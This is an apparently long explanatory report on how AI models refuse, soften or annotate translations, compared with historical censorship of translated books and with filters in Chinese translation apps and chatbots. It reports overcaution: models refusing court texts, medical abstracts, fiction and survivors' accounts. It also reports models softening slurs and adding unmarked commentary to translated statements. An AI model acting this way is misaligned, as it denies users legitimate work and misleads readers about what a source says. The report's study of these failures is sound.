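Length also matters. The court extracts were all longer than 1,000 characters and the salon story was two paragraphs, while Flores-101 consists of single sentences.

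Settings differ as well, since the memoir test ran with Google's adjustable filters on.

Automated counts can miss refusals. A program that checks only for empty output misses every refusal written in words, and one that searches for English apologies misses refusals in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, reports that a model answered a translation request with a refusal in Swahili. An English keyword search missed it, and the refusal entered the project's data labelled as harmless.

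More elaborate checks can wrongly reject accurate translations. The same developers had a language model look for translations that softened the source. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations, all of which turned out to be accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A reported rate of softening in a less common language may therefore reflect the checker's errors more than the translator's behavior.

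### Which topics

The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* makes the strongest claim about topics. It says models block coverage of Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, LGBTQ+ and women's issues, and discrimination at "vastly higher rates" than other news. It argues that the resulting news makes the West look better than it is and leaves out the people with the most to complain about. If true, this would be a serious distortion for anyone who monitors foreign news through such a system. But the post gives no counts, names no models and doesn't describe a sample, so readers can't check the claim or tell how large the difference was.

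The closest published counts come from a different task. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a legitimate request about text someone else wrote. On three English datasets, the models failed to comply cleanly in roughly 3% to 32% of cases. These figures include answers that completed the rewrite but added moral advice, so the rate of outright refusal was lower.

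The researchers looked for bias by dividing each topic's share of the refusals by its share of all the posts. If posts about religion made up 10% of the data and 15% of the refusals, the ratio would be 1.5.

| Target of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Sexual orientation and race or ethnicity also had ratios above 1. These results partly support GDELT's claim, most clearly on religion, but contradict it on gender, because models refused posts about gender less often than the number of such posts would predict. However, models were more likely to refuse a post the more toxic it was, so if the posts about nationality were more toxic than the rest, that alone would raise their ratio. An insult aimed at Muslims is also very different from a news report about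 discrimination against them, so the claim about news still needs its own test.

Refusals and blocks also affect medical texts and fiction. *CAT-Translate* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, occasionally refused requests while generating Japanese–English training data. Many of the refused texts were abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user translating a Chinese fantasy novel into Ukrainian reports 20 blocks in a row from Gemini. The chapter describes a magical creature that can look like a child or an attractive adult, and the filter may have classified this as sexual content about a minor. Another user in the thread, who translates Japanese novels into Chinese, reports blocks on scenes as mild as a child lying awake in a new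 home. These complaints show which kinds of passage are at risk but not how often blocks occur, because people rarely post about translations that work.

### Which languages

In the Swiss court test, results depended heavily on the target language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added comments to 41.2% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 24% of those into other languages. No language was worst for every model, which suggests that safety training covers languages unevenly and that the pattern differs by company.

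The odds of a refusal also depended on the language of the instruction. When Wuhrmann and colleagues wrote the request in the source language rather than the target language, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between target languages because the passage stayed the same. A clerk translating a German ruling into French would therefore face lower odds of a refusal by writing the request in French.

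Refusal rates vary even more in hate-speech rewriting. Im and colleagues found rates above 40% for Gemma 2 on Spanish posts and as low as 0.44% for GPT-4o mini on Chinese ones. The posts came from different datasets, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. The researchers also suspect that models rarely refuse Chinese posts because they fail to detect the hate in them, so a low refusal rate may not be a sign of good judgement.

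Models can refuse more often in less widely used languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical question answering, not translation, in nine languages. None of its four models refused a question in English, German or Spanish, but GPT-4o refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Counting refusals may also understate the gap between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that safety training generally made answers to harmless questions less helpful in other languages than in English. On two of its three test sets, open refusals explained little of the loss, and the models instead gave answers with less information.

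### Softening and added comments

A model that rarely refuses may still change a text a great deal. The best measurement of this comes from paraphrasing within English. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 23,347 sentences containing slurs, obscenities and other sensitive expressions. The model was asked to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. It openly refused only 232 of 70,041 requests (0.33%).

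Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal or polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were which. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about half had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% had become informal or polite. One greeting that used a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual". GPT-4o mini had removed most of the offence, which counting refusals alone would not have shown.

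The effect would probably be smaller in translation than in paraphrasing. A paraphrase has to use different words, and someone who asks for one may not mind a change of tone, but a translator has to match specific words in the source.

The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports similar changes in translated news: refusals to translate mainstream articles, shifts in tone and added commentary. A shift in tone can be as slight as turning "Biden" into "US President Biden", which makes an attack on him sound more respectful. At the other extreme, GDELT describes Kremlin statements whose translations praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin.

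In GDELT's example of commentary, a model translates a Russian government claim about removing Nazis from Ukraine and adds a sentence calling the claim false. The added sentence is not marked as a note, so an analyst could easily take it for part of the statement and report that Moscow had admitted to lying. GDELT says models do this frequently but again gives no counts. The court test at least confirms that models add comments when translating. Gemma 4 did so in about a quarter of cases on very severe texts.

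Some safety tests may encourage models to comment on what they translate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, includes a request to translate a French sentence that calls smoking a pleasure and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The benchmark labels a faithful translation unsafe because it contains no warning or rebuttal, so a developer who wanted a good score would have a reason to train a model to add one.

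### Translating harmful text on purpose

Safety work sometimes requires accurate translations of harmful text. Developers who want a model to decline dangerous requests in Hindi need examples of such requests in Hindi, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate English ones. Paul, Kamath and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), used a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to translate most of their data because it left computer code and formulas intact. But language models often refuse to translate unsafe samples, so the team used a classifier to pick these out, about 5% of the total, and sent them to Google Cloud Translation, a conventional engine. *CultureGuard* (2025), another multilingual safety dataset, was translated with Google's engine for the same reason.

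This arrangement uses a safety classifier to choose a translator rather than to block text. A court or archive could do the same, though its translations of the diverted passages would be somewhat clumsier.

Refusals also affect content moderation. Many languages have no good classifier for abusive posts, so a platform may translate posts into English and run an English classifier on the result. If the model refuses to translate the worst posts, the classifier can't check them. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta tested this arrangement with Llama 3.1 8B in 17 languages. After they trained the model further on translation examples, its refusal rate fell in every language. Annotators checked a sample of texts that a detector had marked as refused by the original model, and found that the retrained model had produced a valid translation of every one.

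The result fits the behavior of older neural systems, which learned only from translations and did not refuse. The extra training improved abuse detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly the widely used ones, but could make it worse in languages with little data.

### An app for survivors

In May 2025, a change to Gemini disrupted an app that helped survivors of rape and other trauma write down what had happened to them and turned their accounts into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. Like translation, this is a transformation task, in which the user has already written the difficult part. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum, the app's developer reports that a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the accounts or returned empty boilerplate, even with every filter disabled.

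Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* names the developer as Jack Darcy, from Brisbane. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps, and that some users got stuck during intake interviews with clients. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the change, so the account of the harm is Darcy's own and the cause remains unclear. The replies quoted in the post look like refusals by the model, while Techzine describes automatic blocking.

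Other developers complained that Google had redirected requests for an earlier preview to the new version without warning. One forum user replied, reasonably, that nobody should build a working service on an experimental model. But the incident also shows how quickly a measured refusal rate can go out of date, since an app could stop working within two days with no change to its code or to the stories users submitted.

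A later study, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), suggests that some models still have difficulty with survivors' accounts. Researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often on the grounds that the descriptions were too graphic. They still refused requests when told that these came from researchers, and they almost always refused when an interview contained a racial slur, even if the speaker did not use it as an insult.

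### Whether the problem has shrunk

Outright failures on general text have become less common. GPT-3.5 failed on about one translation in 180 in 2024, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on one in 5,400 in the Indian-language test. The two tests used different sentences, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *HealMed*, which used a single set of questions, also suggests an improvement. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

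Current systems still fail on some texts. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested translation for emergencies, where a missing sentence could be dangerous, and some translations by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini wrongly triggered OpenAI's content filters. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports apparent refusals of safety-related prompts in a trial of two Gemini 2.5 models. Results on severe material depend heavily on the model; Qwen3 refused none of it, while GPT-OSS refused 7%.

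We don't know whether softening has declined, because nobody has measured it the same way on older and newer models. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score it in their court translations using three language models, but dropped the measure because the models' ratings conflicted on which translations were milder than the original.

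## Censorship of translations, from printed books to online services

Officials and publishers removed passages from translated books long before software did. *Censorship(s) in Translation* (Sariz, 2017) explains that translations attract censors because they carry foreign ideas, which authorities often expect to damage the local culture. A cut is also easier to hide in a translation than in an original work, since few readers own both versions and can read both languages.

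A state can control books through licensing, which requires a publisher to submit each book and print it only with official approval, which can depend on cuts. It can also let publishers print first and punish them afterwards by seizing the books, closing the business or sending someone to prison. Both systems give publishers and translators a reason to practise self-censorship, cutting the text themselves before any official sees it. Removing offensive passages before publication is called expurgation, whoever does it.

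### Spain under Franco

In *Franco's invisible legacy*, Cornellà-Detrell (2019) reports that publishers in Spain had to submit every book to a national board of censors between 1936 and 1966. This licensing system began during the civil war that brought the dictator Francisco Franco to power. *On the Translation of Books under the Francoist Regime* dates the system's formal basis to a 1938 press law, which followed Italian and German models of propaganda.

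The censors had no clear criteria and relied on their own judgement, though they agreed on which subjects needed attention. In the early years they looked almost exclusively for direct attacks on Franco and his regime. Cornellà-Detrell, in an article first published in The Conversation, lists a wider range of targets for the dictatorship as a whole: sexually explicit material, rival political views, improper language and criticism of the Catholic Church. The censors also manipulated the history of the civil war.

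Licensing left written records, and Spanish state archives still hold many censorship files that nobody has studied. Researchers have compared the files on translations of George Orwell with the printed texts. The publishers mostly followed the censor's instructions, but where the censor hesitated, they kept as much of Orwell's testimony as they could. Self-censorship is harder to study in this way because a publisher who removes a paragraph before submitting the book has no reason to record the decision.

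After 1966, publishers no longer had to submit every book, but the authorities could still withdraw any title from circulation. This moved the risk to the publisher, who might now pay for a whole print run and then lose it.

Spain abandoned these policies after Franco died in 1975, but many of the cut texts stayed in print. Cornellà-Detrell gives the example of Ira Levin's horror novel *Rosemary's Baby*. It is available in more than 20 Spanish-language editions, including an electronic one, and all lack two long passages that the censors thought glorified Satan.

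An earlier article by the same scholar, *The Afterlife of Francoist Cultural Policies* (Cornellà-Detrell, 2013), traces what happened to expurgated works after the dictatorship. Some were never republished, some were retranslated, and others were reprinted unchanged. A 2024 news item from the University of Glasgow attributes the surviving cuts to ignorance or a lack of resources, and says most Spaniards do not know about them. A campaign group, the Association for the Recovery of Historical Memory, has formally asked the Spanish government to act.

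A censored passage can stay missing even when nobody still wants it suppressed. A publisher who buys the rights to an old translation also gets the censor's cuts, and may be as unaware as the reader that the text is incomplete. Gaps in a machine translation could persist in the same way once someone has saved, quoted or archived it.

### How Chinese publishers came to do the cutting

In China, publishers make nearly all the cuts themselves. The fullest account of how this affects foreign books is *Censorship and Conscience* (2015), by PEN American Center, part of an international writers' organisation that defends free expression. The report draws on interviews with dozens of authors, editors, translators, publishers and agents.

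According to PEN, the Chinese state controlled publishing in 2015 mainly by controlling publishers. A book needed an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) to be sold legally, and only a limited number of state-run publishers received ISBNs, so private publishers had to find a state-approved partner. If a publisher published something controversial, officials could cut its supply of ISBNs, fine it or close it. In June 2011, they shut down the state-run Zhuhai Publishing House after it published a memoir by Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper owner and critic of the Communist Party.

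Such punishments were rare because publishers were extremely careful. Gray Tan, a literary agent in Taiwan, told PEN that publishers' great fear was being put on a government blacklist without knowing it and then being watched more closely.

Some books were stopped before they were translated. Chinese publishers bought the rights to *American Dervish*, a novel that touches on Islam, extremism and sexuality, but cancelled the contract when the book could not pass the approval process. Translations that went ahead could be missing anything from a word to several chapters' worth of text.

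The best-known case is *Living History*, the memoir of Hillary Clinton, then a US senator. The Chinese edition came out in 2003 without sections about Harry Wu, a campaigner against China's labour camps. Clinton was stunned and demanded that the Chinese publisher withdraw the book, but the publisher called the cuts "minor, technical" changes. Her American publisher, Simon & Schuster, posted the missing passages online in Chinese. When her next memoir, *Hard Choices*, appeared in 2014 with a chapter on the Chinese human rights activist Chen Guangcheng, no mainland publisher would accept it.

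### Authors who did not know

Clinton had the fame and the lawyers to protest. Many of the authors PEN interviewed learned of the cuts to their books well after publication, and a few learned of them from PEN.

On a book tour in China in 2014, the former US poet laureate Robert Hass discovered that the publisher had removed two sentences from his 1,800-word preface to the Chinese edition of his selected poems. They described American students who began reading Chinese poetry out of sympathy for the protesters at Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed a pro-democracy movement in 1989. The rest of the translation was faithful, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

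PEN researchers compared *The Noonday Demon*, a book on depression by Andrew Solomon, then PEN's president, with its Chinese edition. They found that the Chinese edition omitted, without Solomon's knowledge, sections on gay and transgender issues, including some with no sexually explicit content.

In Paul Auster's novel *Sunset Park*, the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo is a minor part of the plot. The Chinese publisher, Shanghai 99, cut several pages about Liu, shortened his name to "L." elsewhere and changed "China" to "Country C". Auster said he never agreed to this. The publisher's deputy editor, Peng Lun, had sent word to him through a journalist in New York, who says Auster consented. Peng admitted he never wrote to Auster's agent to confirm it.

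The Chinese publisher of *Secrets About Men Every Woman Should Know*, a self-help book by Barbara De Angelis, cut about 30% of the text because it found the sexual advice too explicit. Her agent had agreed to the cuts because the book was selling well. De Angelis was amazed when she learned of them from PEN, but said she would probably have approved them anyway.

A small change can distort a book more than a large cut. The Chinese edition of an American journalist's book kept a quotation from the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, but dropped the attribution, which made the journalist appear to have plagiarized it.

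The Chinese edition of Henry Kissinger's *On China* both softened and cut the text. It changed the "tragedy" at Tiananmen Square to an "incident". Kissinger quotes President George H. W. Bush as saying that the United States could not ignore human rights or political reforms in China, but the translation mentions only the reforms. It also omits two pages of conversation with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping. Kissinger's spokeswoman said that he had authorised no changes. He learned of the proposed changes a few weeks before publication and told the publisher that, if asked, he would say he had not authorised them.

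Contracts did not prevent this censorship. They usually required a faithful translation, with no changes unless both sides agreed, but few Western authors or publishers checked the result. Jo Lusby, who ran Penguin's business in China, said her team was unusual in checking. Publishers tend to trust each other's judgement about their own markets.

The cost also discouraged checking translations. Translators quoted PEN about $0.07 a word to compare a Chinese translation with the original, or $7,000 for a 100,000-word book. The American publisher Hachette said its advances from Chinese publishers were generally between $2,000 and $8,500, so a full check could cost as much as the author's advance. PEN suggested checking only the passages likely to attract a censor, which would be far cheaper but would miss unexpected cuts.

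Lusby also warned that not every omission is censorship. Translators sometimes skip a passage because it is too difficult, or because they think it would disgust readers and add little to the story. It may be impossible to tell the reason from the missing text alone.

After the report came out, PEN began working on the problem with a committee of the Association of American Publishers and dozens of publishers, according to the Authors Guild's *PEN Teams with Publishers to Combat Chinese Censorship*.

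### Authors who agreed, bargained or refused

Other authors knew about the cuts and had to decide whether to accept them. Ezra Vogel, a historian at Harvard, allowed the publisher to censor his biography of Deng Xiaoping because he thought it was better for Chinese readers to have 90% of the book than none.

Evan Osnos, who covered China for *The New Yorker*, refused to "revise" about a quarter of *Age of Ambition* and published it in Taiwan instead. He rejects percentages as a measure of censorship, since changing one word can be a substantial loss if a book may call the Tiananmen protests only an "incident".

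Both arguments have some force, and which is stronger depends on what is cut. A biography might remain largely intact without scattered passages, but the same censorship would remove the subject of a book about political repression. Peter Hessler, another *New Yorker* writer, made roughly this distinction. He accepted some changes to three books that were mostly about ordinary life in China, but he and his Chinese editor agreed not to attempt a fourth, *Oracle Bones*, because it included reporting on the Uyghurs and on Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.

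In 2014, every Chinese publisher who looked at *El Hambre*, a 600-page book about world hunger by the Argentine author Martín Caparrós, objected to two pages on China's Great Famine, which killed tens of millions of people around 1960. Caparrós agreed to drop the pages, but he worried that Chinese readers would distrust a history of hunger that never mentioned their own country. He then reflected that people who live under censorship know why certain things go unsaid.

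Some readers appear to know that translated books are censored. Mike Meyer and Joseph Esherick, who both accepted cuts to their books about China, found on their publicity tours that readers and reporters asked what the publisher had removed. But people who attend an author's talk are probably more alert to censorship than most readers, and Chinese writers and activists told PEN that many young people on the mainland did not know the Tiananmen killings had happened.

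### Why vague rules lead to more cuts

China's publishing regulations prohibit broad categories of content, such as material that spreads superstition or obscenity, disturbs public order or undermines national solidarity. Officials rarely explain what these categories cover. Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr argue in *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* that this vagueness makes censorship stricter than if the government did it directly, because frightened publishers remove anything that someone might find sensitive.

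Let *p* be the chance that officials would object to a passage, *L* the publisher's loss if they did, and *c* the loss from cutting the passage, such as a slightly worse book and an annoyed author. A publisher who wants to minimize expected loss will cut the passage whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the loss from closure would be 1,000 times the loss from the cut, the publisher would remove any passage with more than a 0.1% chance of drawing an objection that led to closure.

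With exact rules, the probability *p* that a passage offends an official would always be 0 or 1, and the publisher would cut only what the state prohibits. With vague rules, *p* is between 0 and 1 for many passages. Suppose a list of books contains 100 passages that each have a 2% chance of offending an official. On average, officials would object to two of them, but a cautious publisher cuts all 100.

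Esherick's experience gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The Chinese publisher of his family history, *Ancestral Leaves*, first asked for 27 pages of deletions and revisions. After Esherick pushed back, it settled for nine pages and a statement in the preface that the text had been changed. The book then reached number four on a Chinese nonfiction bestseller list. Evidently, 18 pages of the requested changes were not necessary for publication. This is only one book, however, and officials may also have allowed some of the material changed in the final nine pages.

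Publishers also have to guess what other people will cut out of caution. Peng said that if he had left the passages about Liu in Auster's novel, his state-run partner would have removed them.

Vague rules can also help an author. Hessler writes that his editor, Zhang Jiren, had no absolute list of banned subjects and wanted to publish as accurate a translation as possible without attracting attention from above. Such an editor can use the lack of a clear prohibition to keep a doubtful passage, just as Orwell's Spanish publishers used the censor's hesitation. Overall, vague rules still seem likely to lead to more cutting, because most publishers have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a fuller text. This effect is hard to measure because the state seldom says what it would have demanded.

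Publishers have another reason not to announce the cuts. Streisand and colleagues point out that doing so would make readers curious and send them looking for the missing text. They used software to match the sentences in one chapter of a short introduction to Chinese literature with those in its Chinese edition. One of the sentences missing from the Chinese edition was about the censorship of books.

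### How common the cuts were

PEN could not say what share of translated books lost text, because publishers do not announce their cuts and thousands of them decide separately what to cut. Official figures cover only outright bans. A vice minister said the authorities had blocked 600 of the 275,000 books published in 2008, or about 0.2%.

Agents also thought cuts were rare. Jackie Huang's agency in Beijing sold Chinese publishers the rights to about 1,000 foreign titles a year, and Huang said very few ran into trouble. But Alexa Olesen, who wrote the PEN report, recalls in ChinaFile's *Chinese Censorship of Western Books Is Now Normal. Where’s the Outrage?* being surprised by how often publishers censored Western books of every genre, including apparently harmless ones.

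Both accounts could be partly right. Olesen looked for censored books and talked to people who had stories about them, so PEN's cases are not a fair sample. But the agents would not have heard about cuts nobody reported to them, and several of PEN's authors did not know their own books were incomplete.

### Translation apps and websites

Chinese internet companies work under similar pressure. The state leaves much of the censorship to them, and they use both keyword filters and human reviewers. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that, according to one worker at a major search engine, the first reviewers of flagged material check more than 10,000 items a day. That leaves less than three seconds per item in an eight-hour shift.

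An early case involved the speech-technology company iFlytek, whose translation app dropped politically sensitive terms. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app*, which seems to date from late 2018, describes tests in which the app translated "Taiwan independence" into Chinese as "Taiwan" and a spoken "Tiananmen massacre" as only the character for "big". The app also omitted "Winnie" from "Winnie and Friends", presumably because Chinese internet users had compared President Xi Jinping to Winnie-the-Pooh.

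The result "Taiwan" is particularly misleading because it looks like a complete translation. When the newspaper typed the Chinese for "Taiwan independence" instead, it got an asterisk, which at least suggests that something is missing.

A person close to iFlytek told the newspaper that no government regulation required translation services to block such phrases, and that the company blocked them because many high-profile events in China used its technology. The publishers had reasoned the same way. The blocking was also a choice, since iFlytek's app for Apple phones did not censor the three main terms the newspaper checked, and Baidu's rival app translated everything correctly.

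In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested five translation services available in China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. The researchers work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies censorship and surveillance. They found more than 10,000 automatic censorship rules in total, and every service had some. When a text triggers a rule, the service typically leaves out the sentence or line that triggered it, or returns nothing.

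Only Alibaba told users when it censored a translation. According to Lantern, its notice reads "Query csi check not pass", which few people would understand to mean censorship. The other four services gave no sign, so a user in China with uncensored access to a foreign newspaper might unknowingly get a censored version of an article when translating it with one of them.

Lantern's summary of the study gives an exact total of 11,634 rules and describes where each service looks for them.

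| Service | Text it checks | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Source text | An error message |
| Baidu | Source and target text, with the same rules | None |
| Tencent | Source and target text, with the same rules | None |
| Youdao | Source and target text, with different rules | None |
| Bing | Source text | None |

These checks correspond to the input and output filters around a language model. Because most of the rules are in Chinese, the amount of censorship depends on the direction of translation. Someone translating an English article into Chinese encounters much less censorship with Alibaba or Bing than with the other three, which also check the Chinese output.

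In this study, a rule is a word or combination of words that reliably triggers censorship when the researchers submit it. On Tencent, 15 ways of writing Xi's name triggered censorship, including nicknames and reversed versions. Youdao had by far the most rules, with 9,414 from one general set of tests, but some were strings of repeated or nonsensical characters that no person would have written. The researchers take this as a sign that Youdao also uses a machine-learning classifier. If so, part of the total reflects how the classifier reacts to odd text, and the number of rules is not the length of a list that somebody wrote.

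Tencent applied 4–5% of its censorship rules only some of the time, possibly because its servers had different lists or because the lists changed quickly.

Nearly all the rules were political. In a random sample of 286, most concerned dissidents, Communist Party leaders, Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong or criticism of the government, and only one concerned erotic content. The book publishers worried about both, as the loss of 30% of De Angelis's text shows. The researchers suggest that the censors either did not expect anyone to examine the rules or no longer cared about hiding their political purpose. The tests might also have missed some other way the services handled erotic text.

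### The American service

Microsoft's service, Bing, was stricter than its Chinese competitors in at least one respect. Jeffrey Knockel, one of the researchers, is quoted on the news site Rest of World as saying that if two sentences in a five-paragraph text mentioned Xi, the competitors would delete those sentences and translate the rest, while Bing returned a blank every time (Chiu, 2024).

Lantern's summary disagrees on one point, saying that Tencent also blanked the whole translation when it found Xi's name. Knockel may have been describing how the Chinese services usually behave, with Xi's name on Tencent as an exception.

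Bing's method removes more text, but as with the witness statement, readers can notice a blank page more easily than two missing sentences, so the milder form of censorship may be more effective.

Bing has been the only major foreign translation and search service in China since Google withdrew in 2010. A foreign company might censor more bluntly because its weaker connections with officials make it harder to judge what they will tolerate. That would fit the reasoning about vague rules, but the research does not establish Microsoft's motives. *Missing Links* (2023), an earlier Citizen Lab study of search engines, found over 60,000 censorship rules on eight platforms, including Bing, and also concluded that non-Chinese companies may be no better at resisting censorship demands.

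### Filters in Chinese chatbots

Chinese law now applies similar demands to language models. Rules on generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that may harm national security, wording as open to interpretation as the rules for books. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research from July 2026 that found political requirements have also increasingly entered the country's technical standards for generative AI.

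Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects is not reliable enough to satisfy such rules, because the same model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Companies therefore add separate filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to locate these filters in five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

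The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions. They put each question to every chatbot in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese characters, and repeated this five times over eight days in March 2025. A program typed the questions into the website as a person would, while the researchers recorded and decrypted the data passing between the browser and the company's server so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

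The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each chatbot blocked at least once.

| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The companies all answer to the same government, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. One would expect such a difference if each company has to guess where the limits are. Doubao's users did not necessarily learn more, because a model can also avoid a subject in its answer when no filter blocks the question.

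The filters act at three stages. An input filter checks the question before the chatbot does anything else. Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage in both forms of Chinese. If an input filter blocked a question once, it almost always blocked it in all five runs.

The second stage is the chatbot's web search. Baidu-Chat could stop before it passed on any search results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also stop after the results arrived but before the answer began. By then the user's computer had received links to relevant pages, though the screen did not show them.

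An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Only about 8% of the questions that triggered an output block did so in all five runs, because the model worded its answer differently each time. PaLM's translations of the hair salon story passed or failed the filter just as unpredictably. The question "Who is the leader of China?" contains nothing objectionable, but a correct answer must include Xi's name. In one run, Qwen's server sent a complete and accurate answer, which the website then replaced with a warning about inappropriate content.

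What users saw depended on the company. Qwen and Kimi removed the partial answer and displayed an error. Doubao ended with a one-sentence apology that looked like part of a normal reply, though a brief pop-up also suggested changing the subject. Baidu-Chat was the least open about the censorship. Its server sent the full answer, but the page showed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two, with no error message.

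Language also affected the results. Qwen's input filter blocked two questions about disputed territory in English but usually let the chatbot answer them in Chinese. Location seemed to matter much less. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same kinds of block, so the filters can also affect people who use these websites outside China.

Ablove and colleagues asked questions rather than requesting translations. A user who pasted in a news report about Tiananmen Square and asked for an English translation would presumably face the same input filter, and a translation that named Xi could be blocked at the output stage. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. The filters run on the companies' websites and are absent from the downloadable models, so a translator who runs a downloaded model would avoid them.

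But the model's training would remain, and training can change an answer without blocking it. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, four of its five answers referred to the official announcement and to reports of an extramarital affair. According to the fifth, Qin had not been dismissed but had moved on in a normal staff rotation.

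## Whether a safety filter is a censor

Whether a blocked translation counts as censorship depends partly on what the word means. In law, "censorship" usually means official suppression of speech, but some sociologists and translation scholars use it for anything that limits what people can say.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

*Presentation* (Merkle, 2002), the introduction to a journal issue on censorship and translation, gives the narrow, legal definition, under which a government stops messages already produced from circulating or puts direct official constraints on publication. "Censor" has had a similar sense since 1644, when it could mean an official who inspected books and plays before publication for anything immoral, heretical or harmful to the state. Franco's board of censors fits this definition exactly.

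Many present-day complaints don't fit the narrow definition of censorship, because no government is involved. According to the publisher's description of *Private Censorship* on Portail Universitaire du droit, the "new censorship" involves no book burnings, prosecutions or laws. A looser version of the definition would cover these complaints by counting any case where an authority, public or private, suppresses expression because of its content.

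The broad definition owes much to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He argued that every "field", meaning a social world such as publishing or science with its own rules and ranks, censors people by controlling who gets to speak and in what form. The introduction to Getty's essay collection *Censorship and Silencing* explains that the more a field controls speech in this way, the less necessary explicit bans become. On this definition, academic publishing censors a scholar who never writes in dialect because no journal would print it, even though nobody has rejected anything.

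Merkle links this idea to the work of Gideon Toury, who studied the norms that translators follow. According to Toury, censorship can happen after translation, when someone who may not know the source language edits the text. It can also happen during translation, when translators who have absorbed their culture's norms monitor themselves. Language models have a rough counterpart to each. An output filter can score the target text without comparing it with the source, and safety training can make the model avoid certain wording.

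The legal definition excludes the blocking of Osman Agha's memoir because there is no sign that a government ordered it. The looser version includes it if Google counts as an authority. The broad definition includes it, but also includes style guides, translators' fees and the shortage of Ottoman training data, since all of these affect what people can read.

The Getty introduction raises this breadth as a problem. If censorship is everywhere, calling something censorship is no longer a criticism, and a government ban starts to look like the ordinary effects of a market. Rae Langton, a philosopher who contributed to the collection, therefore reserves the word for something discrete and remediable. A safety filter meets both conditions because it is a separate program that somebody can adjust or switch off, so calling it a censor does not imply that every style guide is one too.

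The legal scholar Frederick Schauer suggests that people call something censorship after they have concluded that the wrong person is controlling content. If so, the dispute over whether a safety filter is a censor is largely about whether an AI company should decide which sentences of a memoir a historian can read.

### Filter and censor compared

| Point | State censor | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
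| Purpose | To protect a government, a religion or public morals | To prevent harmful output and limit the provider's risk |
| Authority | Law, backed by punishment | Control over the provider's own service |
| Object | A work, for a whole public | One request or answer at a time |
| Notice | The publisher usually knows; readers often don't | The developer gets a code; readers may get nothing |
| Consistency | Depends on the official, but a cut affects every copy | The same text can pass once and fail the next time |
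| Appeal | Sometimes possible through bargaining | The developer may change a setting or try again |
| Alternatives | Foreign or banned editions, sometimes at legal risk | Another model or a human translator, usually legal |

Safety filters and censors are most alike in how they make cuts. Both cut text because of its content, using broad categories that leave many doubtful cases. An AI company also has much the same reason as a Chinese publisher to be overcautious, since a harmful answer can cause a scandal, while few people notice a missing sentence.

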